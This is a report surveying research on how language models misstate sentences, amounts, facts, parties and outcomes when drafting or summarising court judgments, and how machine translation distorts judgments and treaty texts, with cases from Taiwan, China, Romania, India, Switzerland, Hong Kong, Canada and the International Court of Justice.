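- **The wrong comparison.** The model sometimes reasoned from similar cases that it remembered. In one case it considered a range of 18 months to two years and settled on 18 months because of "similar precedent cases". If the remembered case is a poor match, the sentence will be wrong too.

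In the last example, a finished judgment would state only "18 months". The judge would not see that the model had considered sentences of up to two years, or that it had relied on a case it could not name.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are out of date. The causes of the errors still matter to anyone designing a drafting tool, because they need different remedies. Searching current legislation can address the gambling-house error but not a badly chosen comparison, which is also a risk for a system like JUSTICE that relies on a single similar case.

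### Amounts in civil judgments

Civil judgments have no prison term to compare. A court may order several people to pay different sums, reject one claim and allow another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, therefore had a model grader, Kimi-K2.5, compare each draft with the real judgment and give five marks, which they combined like this:

score = 0.35 × outcome + 0.20 × liability + 0.25 × amounts + 0.10 × legal basis + 0.10 × handling of several parties or orders

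Liability means who has to answer for the harm and in what shares. Suppose Berg sues Lind in a civil court for his 8,600 euros, and the draft finds for him but orders her to pay only 860. If everything else is right, the draft still gets at least 75% of the marks. Berg would probably consider the error more serious than that, because he sued to get the money.

The researchers tested two ways of producing a judgment in 100 Chinese civil cases. In one, a model wrote the judgment directly from the facts. In the other, models played the judge, the plaintiff and the defendant in a simulated trial, and the model playing the judge then wrote the judgment. The simulated trial raised the total score from 5.11 to 5.19 with Kimi as the judge, from 4.68 to 5.03 with DeepSeek and from 4.98 to 5.31 with GLM. Amounts received the lowest of the five marks in every version.

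These marks deserve some caution because model graders can be very generous, as the Polish exam showed. Kimi also graded its own judgments here, although it gave GLM's judgments the highest total.

A smaller experiment on 30 cases is more relevant to drafting tools. After important stages of the trial, a model summarised what had happened, including the figures, for use in later stages. When the researchers replaced only this model with a weaker one, the mark for amounts in the final judgment fell from 4.73 to 4.27, and the total fell from 5.47 to 5.07. A court that uses one tool to summarise the file and another to draft the judgment could therefore get a wrong amount even if the drafting model is good, and checking the draft against the summary would not reveal the error.

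When the researchers changed the order of the evidence, the total also fell, to 5.09, about as much as when they removed the search for legislation. Human judges are sensitive to order too, but a court can at least run the same case through software twice and compare the results.

### Taiwan's drafting system

Taiwan came close to putting such a tool into its courts. The Judicial Yuan, which runs them, had the telecoms company Chunghwa Telecom build a system that would draft judgments for two offences, drunk driving and assisting fraud. The developers trained it on judgments from 1996 to 2021. Winkler Partners, a Taiwanese law firm, explains that the Judicial Yuan chose these offences because the facts are fairly simple and there is only one charge. Both offences are also common, and drunk driving made up 21.4% of criminal prosecutions in 2020 and 17.9% in 2021.

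The judge was to enter the verdict, whether the defendant had confessed and which articles of law applied. The system would then write the operative part, the sentence, the facts, the reasons and the citations. Taiwan's Central News Agency reported that the system could fill in the facts of the crime automatically, according to Welch's *Taiwan's AI Courts + Taipei Meetup Sept 5*.

These accounts do not list the sentence among the program's inputs. In *Courts to trial AI to draft rulings*, Wu and Chung report from an anonymous source that the program would use earlier judgments to gauge it. The tool would therefore have copied the verdict but generated the sentence, so it could have made both kinds of error in one document. Officially, the judge still decided the sentence and could change the draft. But the same source put the workload at nearly 60 cases a month for each criminal judge, and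 a judge satisfied with a draft could enter it as the ruling straight away. A busy judge might well accept a sentence that looked reasonable.

Some legislators feared the system would be a "guilty judgement generator". The Judicial Yuan replied that it wrote only drafts and that judges would still establish the facts and make the final decision. Others worried that the system would learn from old judgments that were wrong. A court could check every figure it had entered and still miss these mistakes, because they would be in the parts the system supplied.

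The Judicial Yuan postponed the system's trial run from September to November 2023 and limited it to drunk-driving cases in the Shilin and Tainan district courts. When Winkler Partners described these plans on 1 November, no court had used the system on real cases. The Judicial Yuan later suspended the system, as Liu (2026) notes in *The Limits of Generative AI in the Drafting of Judicial Documents*, a thesis on court documents in Taiwan and the United States. None of these accounts gives an error rate for the system.

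Liu proposes a "traffic light" rule that roughly separates deciding from copying. It would bar models from helping to establish facts, apply the law or reach a verdict. Models could still write routine enforcement documents, which follow a fixed format, as long as a person gave final confirmation.

*A Keyword-Guided Training Approach to Large Language Models for Judicial Document Generation* (Peng and Lei, 2025) describes a way to train models to draft judgments, using 9,103 Taiwanese judgments in injury cases. One model extracted keywords from each judgment, and another learned to write a judgment from them. Peng and Lei scored the drafts with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a draft shares with the original judgment. The training raised one ROUGE score for a Taiwanese model from 0.37 to 0.52.

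One of Peng and Lei's model-drafted judgments sentenced the defendant to eight months in prison, or a fine at a daily rate. In the model's source text, the punishment was given only as "as stated in the main text", meaning the operative part of a Taiwanese judgment. The model had not been asked to decide a sentence, but judgments of this kind state one at that point, so it made one up. Peng and Lei warn that such a draft could still get a high ROUGE score because many of its other words are right.

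This is only one example, so it isn't evidence of how often models do this. It does show what could happen if a judge forgot to enter Lind's fine. The software might leave the fine out, which a careful reader could notice, or invent a plausible one. A safer tool would mark the gap and not produce the judgment until the judge had filled it.

### What is known about copying errors

None of these benchmarks measures how often a model changes a charge or sentence supplied by the judge. AR-BENCH does not measure this either, because researchers inserted its wrong charges and penalties.

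Accuracy figures from courts can be hard to interpret. Asia Business Daily reports that the Suzhou Intermediate People's Court in China has piloted AI drafting in disputes over loans, employment and housing leases. The figure in the article's headline, *A Country Where AI Writes Court Rulings... Chinese Courts Claim "70% Accuracy"*, could be the share of drafts that judges accepted unchanged, the share of individual orders that were correct, or the share of the text that survived editing. Each would mean something very different for someone who relies on the judgment.

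An extra experiment in *JUSTICE* comes closest to testing whether a model accurately copies the charge and sentence it is given. It replaced the system's own form with one containing the real charge, articles, prison term and fine, and the second model wrote the judgment from that. A judge would use a drafting tool in roughly this way. The drafts improved clearly, especially in their wording. The experiment was meant to find out how good the system could become, and *JUSTICE* reports the result as higher average scores, but a court would want to know how many drafts gave a different sentence from the one on the form.

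The setup also left room for errors. The instructions described the form as the "main reference" for the decision but did not tell the model to copy it exactly. They also included the complete judgment in a similar case, and the model could copy the charge or sentence from that case by mistake. A court tool that uses old judgments as examples of style would create the same risk.

Weak models can copy from an example judgment instead of writing about the case at hand. In *JuDGE*, the Chinese legal model HanFei scored 0.865 for charges when it had only the facts, but 0.112 when its instructions also included example judgments. *JuDGE* reports that the legal models' drafts often reused parts of the examples and ignored the actual case. Some of the fall may be due to drafts that the scoring software could not read. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved slightly with examples, from 0.924 to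 0.938, so a stronger model may avoid the problem. Even so, a court that gives its software an old judgment to imitate should first remove the names, charges and figures.

With little change, the scoring software from JuDGE could measure how accurately a model copies a judge's decision into a draft. JuDGE reports that the software correctly reads more than 99% of Chinese judgments in the standard format. The test would have to give the model the judge's decision along with the facts, and replace the closeness score with an exact match. A draft that changed 14 months to 13 would then score 0 instead of 0.93.

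## Misstated facts, parties and outcomes

Besides the court's orders, a judgment recounts what happened, who did it, what each side argued and what a lower court decided. Software can get these wrong even when it copies Lind's prison term and fine correctly.

### Three routes to a false statement

A model can invent a fact. If the notes on Lind's case do not explain how Berg found the flat, the model might add that he answered an online advertisement, because many victims of this kind of fraud do. Nothing in the file supports the sentence, but a judge who read the file two weeks ago might not question it. American courts have also issued orders containing invented material, as in the CorMedix and Payne cases.

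A model can also mix up people, dates or stages of the case. A draft might have Lind paying Berg for the flat, or give the date of her arrest as the date of the fraud. Searching the case file for the draft's names and dates will not reveal such an error, because they all appear in the file.

A model can also repeat an error that is already in the case papers. Suppose a claimant's lawyer typed 6,800 euros in the claim, but the bank statement shows 8,600. A draft that follows the claim will give the wrong amount, and checking it against the claim will not reveal the error. A judge who notices the wrong figure cannot tell from the draft alone whether the lawyer or the model swapped the digits.

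### How an appeal can come out backwards

Appeal judgments are especially prone to mix-ups because they describe at least two decisions, and they may spend longer on the one under appeal than on their own. Suppose the café owner who lost her case over the terrace appeals, and the higher court writes:

> The court below held that the city was entitled to close the terrace because the neighbours' noise diary was convincing. The city submits that this was right. We disagree. The diary covers only eleven days, and nobody measured the noise. We allow the appeal and set aside the closure order.

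A model summarises this as: "The court held that the city was entitled to close the terrace, because the neighbours' noise diary was convincing."

The model left out the word "below", which makes it appear that the café owner lost a case she won. The remaining words all come from the judgment in the same order, so the sentence would score highly on a measure of shared words, and a search for unfamiliar names or figures would find none. A hurried reader who looks for the sentence in the judgment will find one that is nearly identical.

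A model can also reverse the outcome by confusing the parties. Readers need to know who appealed to understand who won when "the appeal is dismissed". If the prosecution had appealed because it thought Lind's sentence too short, a dismissal would be a win for her. A summary that reported the dismissal correctly but named Lind as the appellant would make it look as if she had lost.

Real systems make similar mistakes. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a report on Chinese law by Qwen_DR, a system that searches for sources and reads them before it writes. The report cited a real appeal judgment about a family property agreement and said the court had treated one clause, on the transfer of land-use rights, as a gift contract. One party had argued this to revoke the gift, but the court rejected the argument because the clause could not be separated from the rest of the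 agreement. The case was classed as a "gift contract dispute", which may have caused the error, although that label describes the type of dispute and not the result. A lawyer who looked up the case number would have found a genuine judgment that supports the opposite point. The false summary in TriBench-Ko's mortgage case similarly said that the Supreme Court had agreed with the lower court.

One precaution is to have the software identify each court and party before it describes the outcome. *Vichara* (2026), a system that predicts and explains Indian appeal judgments, records who appealed, who responded and which court is deciding the present appeal. One of its prompts instructs the model to describe only that court's final ruling. The same design would suit a summariser if it also recorded partial success. Vichara counts a partly successful appeal as a success, which would leave out that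 an appellant won on the fine but lost on the conviction.

### Answering from memory and working from a text

How often a model invents things depends partly on whether it answers from memory or works from a document. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) found that models answering from memory were wrong between 58% (ChatGPT 4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time when asked direct questions about random US federal cases. Models have improved greatly since then, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), but hallucinations appeared in court filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026.

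Error rates for models working from memory are a poor guide to the tasks in this report, because a court that wants a judgment summarised will give the model the judgment. Supplying the text usually reduces errors. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the laws and precedents that three models mentioned in their exam answers. When the prompt contained sample answers but no legislation, 30.8% of the mentions by OpenAI's o3 were false. Adding the text of the law reduced this to 22.8%. The same change cut the rate for Claude 3 Opus from 17.6% to 5.1%, but GPT-4o barely improved, from 11.5% to 10.2%. All three models are now old, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

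A model can draw on what it learned in training even when the prompt contains a document. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) changed the page numbers in real legal citations and asked GPT-5 whether the cited page supported the statement. In one citation to a 1943 Supreme Court decision, the correct page, 462, was changed to 457. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the target content "includes this exact language". The language appears in the decision but not on that page, so the model may have remembered it from training and reported it as something it had just read. A judge would probably find such an answer reassuring because it quotes the words that supposedly support the statement.

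### Early tests on whole judgments

For *How Ready are Pre-trained Abstractive Models and LLMs* (2023), Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh had ChatGPT and several other models summarise 100 judgments of India's Supreme Court. In a contempt case, ChatGPT reported that four named people had been convicted and sentenced, but they were the appellants' lawyers. Another model, trained on American documents, inserted references to a New York federal court into summaries of Indian cases.

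Models of that time could take in only a few thousand words, so the researchers cut each judgment into pieces of at most 1,024 words and joined the summaries of the pieces. A model that processes one piece at a time can easily mix up people and their roles. Software checked what share of the names in each summary appeared in the judgment, and the better of ChatGPT's two versions scored about 92%. This check would have counted the four lawyers as correct, because the judgment names them.

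*CaseSumm* (Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues, 2025) collects 25,600 US Supreme Court opinions from 1815 to 2019, each with its official summary, which a lawyer employed by the Court writes and the justices approve. The paper compares GPT-4 Turbo with Mistral 7B, a small open model that the researchers tested both as released and after extra training on the official summaries.

Second- and third-year law students then read opinions and ranked five summaries of each without knowing their sources. One summary was by GPT-4 Turbo and one by the trained Mistral. The others were the official summary and summaries from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and Oyez, a free site about the Court. The students generally ranked GPT-4 Turbo highest, particularly for clarity, and often placed it above the official summary. It did about as well as the official summaries on factual errors. But the students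 found at least one false fact in roughly a fifth of the trained Mistral's summaries, even though that model had the best overall scores for similarity to the official wording.

Heddaya and colleagues compared the reported errors with the opinions. These are some of them:

| Error in | Model | What the summary had | What the opinion had |
|---|---|---|---|
| A citation | Mistral | *Sherbert v. Velelline* | *Sherbert v. Verner* |
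| A personal detail | Mistral | An applicant to law school was Black | He was not a minority applicant |
| A sequence of events | Mistral | Police held a man incommunicado for five or seven days after he signed a statement | He testified that this lasted until five or seven days after his arrest |
| Procedural history | Mistral | A trial court ruled for a prisoner and found Texas's death penalty scheme unconstitutional | The trial court rejected every ground that he raised |
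| The Court's reasoning | GPT-4 Turbo | The Court rejected the state's interest in preserving the flag as a national symbol | The Court assumed that the interest was valid, and ruled against the state anyway |

The procedural error is a real example of the kind of mistake in the café owner's case, since it reverses what a lower court decided. GPT-4 Turbo's mistake about the flag is harder to catch because the summary has the right winner. It would mainly harm a lawyer in a later case, who might cite the Court as rejecting an argument it left open.

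The student test covered only 33 different cases, and the students may have missed subtle errors in opinions they were reading for the first time, so the test is better evidence of the kinds of error than of their frequency. The opinions are also famous enough for the models to have learned about many of them in training, which may have made the summaries more accurate than summaries of ordinary trial judgments would be.

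### Results on newer models

More recent models usually get simple facts right. In *Gavel* (2026), a test of summaries of long legal cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 out of 1 for the filing date and 0.80 for the judge's name. It scored below 0.7 for the parties and between 0 and 0.12 for three items about settlements. A case has one filing date but may have dozens of parties, and a model can lose marks by naming only some of them. Most lost marks seem to come from missing information. Across models, summaries gave too little on an item at a median rate of 76.5%, and too much at a median rate of 26.5%.

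Language models still describe court decisions less accurately than laws. Li and colleagues ran seven systems on 72 Chinese legal research tasks and had a model grader compare each description of a law or case with its source. The grader gave 1 point to a faithful description, 0.5 to one that left out something important, and 0 to one that contradicted the source. Qwen_DR, which cited by far the most cases, averaged 0.96 for laws and 0.80 for cases.

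The figure for cases is too generous. Qwen_DR cited 158 cases, and the researchers' software could not find 37 of them. The scoring appears to give full marks for faithfulness whenever there is no source to compare, because the few other systems whose cited cases were all untraceable scored a perfect 1. Without those 37 cases, Qwen_DR's score falls to about 0.74:

- points for all 158 cases ≈ 158 × 0.80 ≈ 126.5
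- points for the 121 cases found ≈ 126.5 − 37 = 89.5
- average for the cases found ≈ 89.5 ÷ 121 ≈ 0.74

This score combines omissions with contradictions, so it does not show how many rulings the system reported as their opposite. People checked a sample of the grader's labels for how faithfully reports described cases, and agreed exactly with 88% of them.

*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that search for and use legal sources to answer questions on Chinese law. Its list of errors includes invented facts, confused parties and wrong procedural outcomes. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made at least one error of some kind in 89% to 92% of their attempts. These figures don't show what share of court drafts would contain a mistake, because the test included only those multiple-choice-style questions that six other models got wrong on every try, and it counted errors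 anywhere in the working, even when the final answer was right.

Still, the errors have changed since 2023. Current models can usually read a whole judgment at once, and no error in the 2026 results resembles the New York court that appeared in Indian cases. The remaining errors are more often arguments attributed to the wrong party, decisions attributed to the wrong court, and omissions. It is unclear how common these errors are in summaries of ordinary judgments, because no one seems to have repeated CaseSumm's human check on the newest models.

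### A case-file summariser in Romanian courts

The first part of a Romanian court decision has to summarise the relevant documents in the case file, so a mistake in the summary becomes a mistake in the judgment. *Leveraging Language Models for Document Summarization in the Romanian Judicial System* (Bădoiu, Gutu-Robu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built to write this part using Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough for courts to run on their own servers.

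In the first version, the model read the whole file and wrote several candidate summaries. Software then looked for names and legal articles that were not in the file. If a candidate had only a few, the software deleted the sentences containing them. If it had more, the software discarded the candidate. Model graders then chose the best remaining candidate. The summaries still had inconsistent dates, told events out of order and confused plaintiffs with defendants. The filter could not prevent confusion between the parties, because both parties' names are in the file. It could also cause omissions, since deleting a sentence with an invented name also removes anything true in it.

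The second version splits the job into steps:

1. A model marks the passages in each document that give the parties, claims, arguments, legal grounds and evidence.
2. A person checks the marked passages.
3. Separately trained versions of the model shorten or rewrite each kind of passage.
4. A program puts the pieces together.

In the first step, the model only labels words already in the text, so it cannot invent anything, though it can label the wrong words. Rewriting could still introduce errors after a person has checked the marked passages. The design allows for another human check after the rewriting.

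Bădoiu and colleagues compared the tool's summaries with human-written ones in 100 cases. The second version had a BERTScore of 0.904, which they describe as over 90% semantic similarity. This does not mean that 90% of the statements were correct. The version that confused plaintiffs with defendants scored 0.820, and the model without special training, whose summaries the researchers considered inadequate, scored 0.641.

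The researchers judged the second version's summaries to be factually accurate, but they give no count of factual errors. Several Romanian courts now use the tool and have given positive feedback. The case files are confidential, so only someone with access could count the wrong parties, dates and amounts in the same 100 summaries.

### Rulings based on filings with a planted error

A summary of a case file should report what the parties claim, even when those claims are wrong. If Berg's lawyer typed 6,800 euros, the Romanian tool should report that as Berg's claim. In a ruling, however, the court has to establish which amount is right.

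Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested how eight models handle one side's false statement about the history of a case, usually about what the lower court had decided. For each of 120 real US Supreme Court cases, they gave the models the facts, the legal question and excerpts from both sides' arguments, with the false statement planted in one side's excerpts. The models also had the record, which gave the correct version. Each model had to begin its ruling with the procedural history, which made the misstated point hard to avoid.

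The error went sometimes to the side that had won the real case and sometimes to the side that had lost. With two versions of the instructions, this produced 3,832 usable rulings:

| Treatment of the planted error | Rulings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it as true | 111 | 2.9% |
| Identified it as wrong | 634 | 16.5% |
| Gave the correct fact without mentioning the error | 2,988 | 78.0% |
| Did not address the point | 99 | 2.6% |

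Three models, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, wrote 81 of the 111 rulings that adopted the error. The true number of adoptions may be lower, because a model grader assigned the labels, and when three people reviewed a sample, a majority of them confirmed only 5 of the sample's 15 adoptions. Adjusting for this brings the overall adoption rate to about 1%, although one reviewer's stricter reading would put it at 13%.

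The models were much less reliable at pointing out the error. They did so in 9% of rulings with basic instructions and in 25% when the instructions also listed a judge's duties, such as assessing arguments against the evidence in the record. The rate at which they adopted the error stayed at about 3%. The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5 pointed out the error in 53% of rulings with basic instructions and 84% with the added list, while GPT-5.6 Luna almost never did with either.

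A judge who receives a silently corrected draft will have the right history but no warning that one side misstated it. The judge needs that warning if the side's argument depends on the false version. For example, if counsel argues that the Supreme Court should defer to a lower court's finding, and the lower court found the opposite, the argument has lost its basis. The labels cover only how each ruling treated the planted fact, not whether the rest of its reasoning relied on the error.

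Memorisation may also partly explain the low rate of adoption. Supreme Court cases are widely discussed in articles, textbooks and web pages, so the models had probably encountered many of them in training. The researchers withheld the real outcome, but the facts and arguments would often be enough to identify a case. A model that had learned in training which side won in the lower court could state this without comparing counsel's version with the record. The models typically opened every file in the folder, including the correct record, but Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show whether the models relied on the record.

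A model could not rely on memory in Lind's case, because no textbook discusses it. Unpublished or invented cases would be a fairer test for everyday court work. Researchers could also alter the record of a famous case and see whether the model's ruling follows the altered record or the real history. Even these tests would assume that the file contains the correct fact. If the claim is the only document that gives the amount Berg paid, a model cannot check the figure and can at best note that nobody has proved it.

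The same researchers found that models often overstate evidence. In a separate task, the eight models wrote reports for British parliamentary inquiries from written evidence. Two witnesses had each attached two limitations to a claim, such as a small sample or a restricted area. When the reports cited these claims, they dropped both limitations 39% of the time. Human reviewers disagreed widely about what counted as dropping a limitation, so the exact rate is uncertain. A draft judgment would make the same kind of error if it stated that a neighbour saw Lind with the keys to the flat, when she had testified that she thought she had seen this but that it was dark.

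## Mistranslated judgments and treaty text

People who need a translation usually don't read the original language, so they can't check it the way a reader can check a summary of Lind's judgment against the judgment itself. A wrong word is also easy to overlook in a translation that has the same length, headings and paragraph numbers as the original.

### How a single word goes wrong

A translation that omits nothing can still change what a court ordered by mistranslating a verb such as "shall". "The registry shall return the laptop" gives Lind a right to have it back. "Should return" is closer to advice, and "may return" lets the registry choose. These verbs rarely have exact counterparts in other languages. The German *soll* looks like "shall", but in German administrative law it usually means that an authority must act unless the case is unusual, which is weaker than "must" and stronger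 than "should".

A legal procedure in one system may have no equivalent in another. In a German criminal court, a *Berufung* is an appeal that reopens the facts, and a *Revision* is an appeal on points of law only. English uses "appeal" for both. Swiss courts also use both words, but in Switzerland a *Revision* is a request to reopen a judgment that is already final. A translator therefore has to know which country's court wrote the text, and a program that receives one paragraph at a time may not have that information.

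A program may also give a legal term its everyday meaning. *A comparative evaluation of machine translation vs. human translation for legal texts* (Abdelaal and Al Sawi, 2025) gives the example of "consideration", which in contract law is something of value that the parties exchange. English courts generally won't enforce a promise made without consideration, which a bad translation could turn into a promise made without much thought.

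Abdelaal and Al Sawi also compared ChatGPT and Google Translate with published human translations of 16 Arabic legal texts. In one text, the writer tells a guardian to carry out his duties. ChatGPT translated these duties as "the responsibilities of this will", and Google Translate rendered the instruction as "stand up Regarding these commandments". The Arabic words for guardianship, will and commandments share a root and look alike in writing. ChatGPT's error is more dangerous because it reads well, while Google's sentence is so odd that a reader would probably ask for a better translation.

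### Which language version of a treaty counts

Courts often have to apply treaties that exist in several languages. Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out what happens when the versions differ:

- If states authenticated a treaty in several languages, meaning that they formally adopted those texts as official, each text is equally authoritative, unless the treaty or the parties give one of them priority.
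- A version in any other language is authentic only if the treaty provides for this or the parties agree.
- The law presumes that the terms have the same meaning in every authentic text.
- If the texts still differ after a court has applied the usual methods of interpretation, the court adopts the meaning that best reconciles them, having regard to the treaty's object and purpose.

A machine translation of a treaty therefore has no authority of its own, however accurate it is. A judge who uses one still has to read an authentic text before deciding what a state must do.

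Language versions are presumed to have the same meaning, so courts have little reason to compare them until somebody argues that they differ. Prieto Ramos and Morales (2025), in *Interlinguistic Concordance in International Adjudication*, counted how often two international bodies explicitly compared versions. The Court of Justice of the European Union did so in 246 of its 7,117 judgments from 2013 to 2020 (3.5%), mostly with versions of EU legislation. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization did so in 38 of 148 reports from 1995 to 2020 (26%). Comparison is far easier at the WTO, which has three official languages, than in the EU, which has 24. Only 26 of the 246 EU judgments referred to all 24 versions.

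These figures are not error rates, partly because they leave out any discrepancy that no party noticed. Prieto Ramos and Morales found that translation problems could explain some of the EU discrepancies, but they found no sign of this in the WTO cases.

### The LaGrand case

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, had to reconcile two versions of its own Statute in *LaGrand* (2001). Arizona had sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death for a killing during a bank robbery. The authorities had not told them of their right to contact the German consulate. After Arizona executed Karl, Germany took the United States to the ICJ. On 3 March 1999 the Court issued provisional measures, under which the United States "should take all measures at its disposal" to prevent Walter's execution until the Court had decided the case. Arizona executed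 him the same day.

The US Solicitor General had told the US Supreme Court that such measures were not binding. Whether that was right depended partly on Article 41 of the ICJ's Statute, which gives the Court its power over provisional measures:

| English text | French text |
|---|---|
| The Court may "indicate" measures | The Court may *indiquer* measures |
| Measures which "ought to be taken" | Measures which *doivent être prises* ("must be taken") |
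| Notice of the measures "suggested" | Notice of *ces mesures* ("these measures") |

The United States relied on the English wording, in which "ought" and "suggested" sound like advice. The ICJ found that the two texts were equally authentic and that the Statute had no rule for choosing between them. It therefore applied the last rule of Article 33, which it regarded as customary law binding on all states. Article 41 is meant to stop a state from destroying disputed rights before the Court can rule on them, and measures that a state could ignore would not achieve this. The ICJ concluded that its provisional measures are binding and, by 13 votes to 2, that the United States had breached them.

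Even a definite article can affect how a legal text is interpreted. *When machines meet gavel* (Elsayed, 2025) describes the dispute over UN Security Council Resolution 242 of 1967, which called on Israel to withdraw its forces "from territories occupied" in that year's war. The French text has *des territoires occupés*, which readers can take to mean all the occupied territories. The English text has no "the" before "territories", and Israel argued that a partial withdrawal would satisfy it.

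### How the MQM scheme counts errors

Translation researchers often classify errors with a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). The version that Elsayed describes has eight main types of error, including terminology (the wrong technical term), accuracy (a distorted, added or missing meaning) and fluency (faulty grammar or awkward wording). An annotator marks each error, assigns it a type and decides how serious it is. A critical error, which could cause real harm or defeat the translation's purpose, costs 10 points. A major error costs 5 and a minor one costs 1. The score is then:

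score = (1 − penalty points ÷ number of words in the source text) × 100

Suppose Lind's judgment has 2,000 words and a translation gives her conviction as embezzlement instead of fraud. If this critical error is the only one, the score is (1 − 10 ÷ 2,000) × 100 = 99.5%. Ten misplaced commas would give the same score. A court that accepted every translation above 98% would accept this one. It would do better to reject any translation with a critical error, whatever its score.

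The scores also depend on the grader. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports low agreement for both human and model annotators. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), two Gemini models checked Claude Sonnet 4.5's translations of legal test questions from Bangladesh. One found major or critical errors in 14.1% of the translations, and the other, an older and lighter model, found them in 1.7%.

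### Egypt's arguments before the International Court of Justice

Elsayed applied MQM to a speech that Egypt's representative gave at the ICJ on 21 February 2024, during hearings on Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory. YouTube's speech recognition had turned the half-hour speech into an English transcript of 3,553 words, which Google Translate then put into Arabic. Elsayed used three of the scheme's error types and counted 17 errors:

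| Type | Errors | Critical | Major | Minor | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| Accuracy | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 41 |
| Fluency | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 26 |
| Total | 17 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 93 |

Each type on its own scores about 99%, and all three together score 97.4%. Elsayed calls this an outstanding performance but still recommends that a person edit such translations. Her praise seems too generous given the critical errors. *Jus in bello*, the law on how parties may fight a war, became "the law of Bello". The ICJ's opinion on Israel's wall became an opinion held by the wall. "This august court" became a court of the month of August, and the court's refusal "to second guess" a decision became a refusal of "the second guess".

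A listener would probably notice most of these errors because they make no sense, but one of the fluency errors is more likely to mislead. The speaker said that in 1967 international law recognised neither preemptive nor preventive self-defence. Self-defence is preemptive when an attack is about to happen and preventive when a state merely expects one at some later time. Google used the same Arabic word for both, which removed the distinction. Elsayed classes this as duplication, a fluency error, but a lawyer might well call it an accuracy error.

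Some of the mistakes began in the transcript, where speech recognition had capitalised "August" and turned "Kosovo" into "kovo". When Elsayed corrected the spelling of Kosovo, Google's translation of that phrase improved. The study covers one speech and one general-purpose translation program, so it cannot give an error rate for judgments. It also slightly undercounts errors, because Elsayed counts one per example and some examples contain two.

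### Tests on judgments and other court texts

The most detailed recent count for judgments comes from India, where the Supreme Court and the High Courts work in English. Singh, Boyshana and colleagues (2026), in *Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation*, had professional translators put judgments into Mizo, a language with about 830,000 speakers. They used most of the sentences to train NLLB-200, a translation model made by Meta, and kept 1,000 for testing. In 230 test sentences chosen for their legal terms, they compared the model's translation with the human one:

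| What the model did | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Kept an English term that the translator put into Mizo | 50 (21.7%) |
| Put into Mizo a term that the translator kept in English | 19 (8.3%) |
| Chose a word with a different legal meaning | 5 (2.2%) |
| Left the sentence in English | 4 (1.7%) |
| Dropped a clause | 2 (0.9%) |

The most common error is frustrating for someone who reads only Mizo, but it is visible. The five changes of legal meaning are worse. In one, "accused" became a Mizo word for "troublemaker", which suggests wrongdoing before any court has ruled. The model copied 96.7% of names and similar details correctly, but it made "District Councils" singular, which could refer to a different public body.

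BLEU, a common automatic score, would not show which errors matter. It counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a human one, so a model scores higher when it copies English abbreviations. Sentences with abbreviations scored 34, and those with legal terms only 20. The results also don't show how well India's court software works, because Singh and colleagues tested a small research model and not SUVAS, the translation program that the Supreme Court launched in 2019.

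For Switzerland, Niklaus, Merane and colleagues (2025), in *SwiLTra-Bench*, collected more than 180,000 translated passages from laws, Supreme Court press releases and headnotes, which are short official summaries of leading decisions. The collection has no full judgments. People with Swiss law degrees compared a sample of machine translations with the official ones and gave each a mark out of 100 for accuracy and completeness:

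| Model | Laws | Headnotes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.6 | 89.2 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 89.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained on Swiss texts | 85.7 | 84.9 |
| MADLAD-400-7B, a translation model | 83.8 | 71.8 |

Every model did worse on headnotes than on legislation, which suggests that results for legislation overstate how well a model would translate a court's reasoning. The experts also agreed less about headnotes, although two experts' marks for the same translation differed by less than 30 points in 92% of cases. An automatic grader that used GPT-4o to apply MQM ranked o1 above Claude for both kinds of text, whereas the experts ranked Claude above o1. All four models are now old. Their average marks also do not show how many translations changed a duty or a party.

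*TransLaw* (Xuan and Kit, 2025) describes a system for translating full judgments from Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal, which divides the job among several copies of a model. One copy looks up legal terms in the Hong Kong Department of Justice's glossaries, and another translates a sentence using those terms and the sentences before it. Four more check the translation's meaning, terms, citations and style, and send it back if they find a problem. All thirteen models tested translated better in this system than alone. GPT-4o's score on xCOMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, rose from 69 to 85. When the researchers removed the glossary, the scores of the three models they tested fell by almost five points.

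Ten certified legal translators then marked three Chinese versions of one 2021 judgment without knowing which was which. They rated the new system's version, made with GPT-4o, above the official human translation for accuracy but below it for coherence and style. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one judgment, and average marks can again hide a serious error.

Xuan and Kit estimate that a human translation of that judgment would cost about 1,390 US dollars, and a machine translation with human editing about 464. The second figure assumes that editors charge their ordinary rate, which may be too low if they have to check every term against the English.

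### The Supreme Court of Canada's trial

Canada's Supreme Court has a strong reason to want cheap translations. It has issued its judgments in English and French since the Official Languages Act of 1969, but about 6,000 earlier ones exist in only one language. Translating their 30 million words by hand would cost 62.6 to 68.9 million Canadian dollars, according to Lenczner Slaght's *"Non": Federal Court Refuses a $68.9 Million Translation Bill* (2026).

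National Magazine's *AI is not the panacea to translate court rulings* reports that the office of the court's registrar tried machine translation on several decisions and found errors and inconsistencies. A senior official at the court called this worrying and said it could undermine public confidence in the justice system. The article does not give the number or kind of errors, the number of decisions or the name of the software. The trial shows that the court was dissatisfied with the tools of about 2024, but another court could not use it to estimate its own risk.

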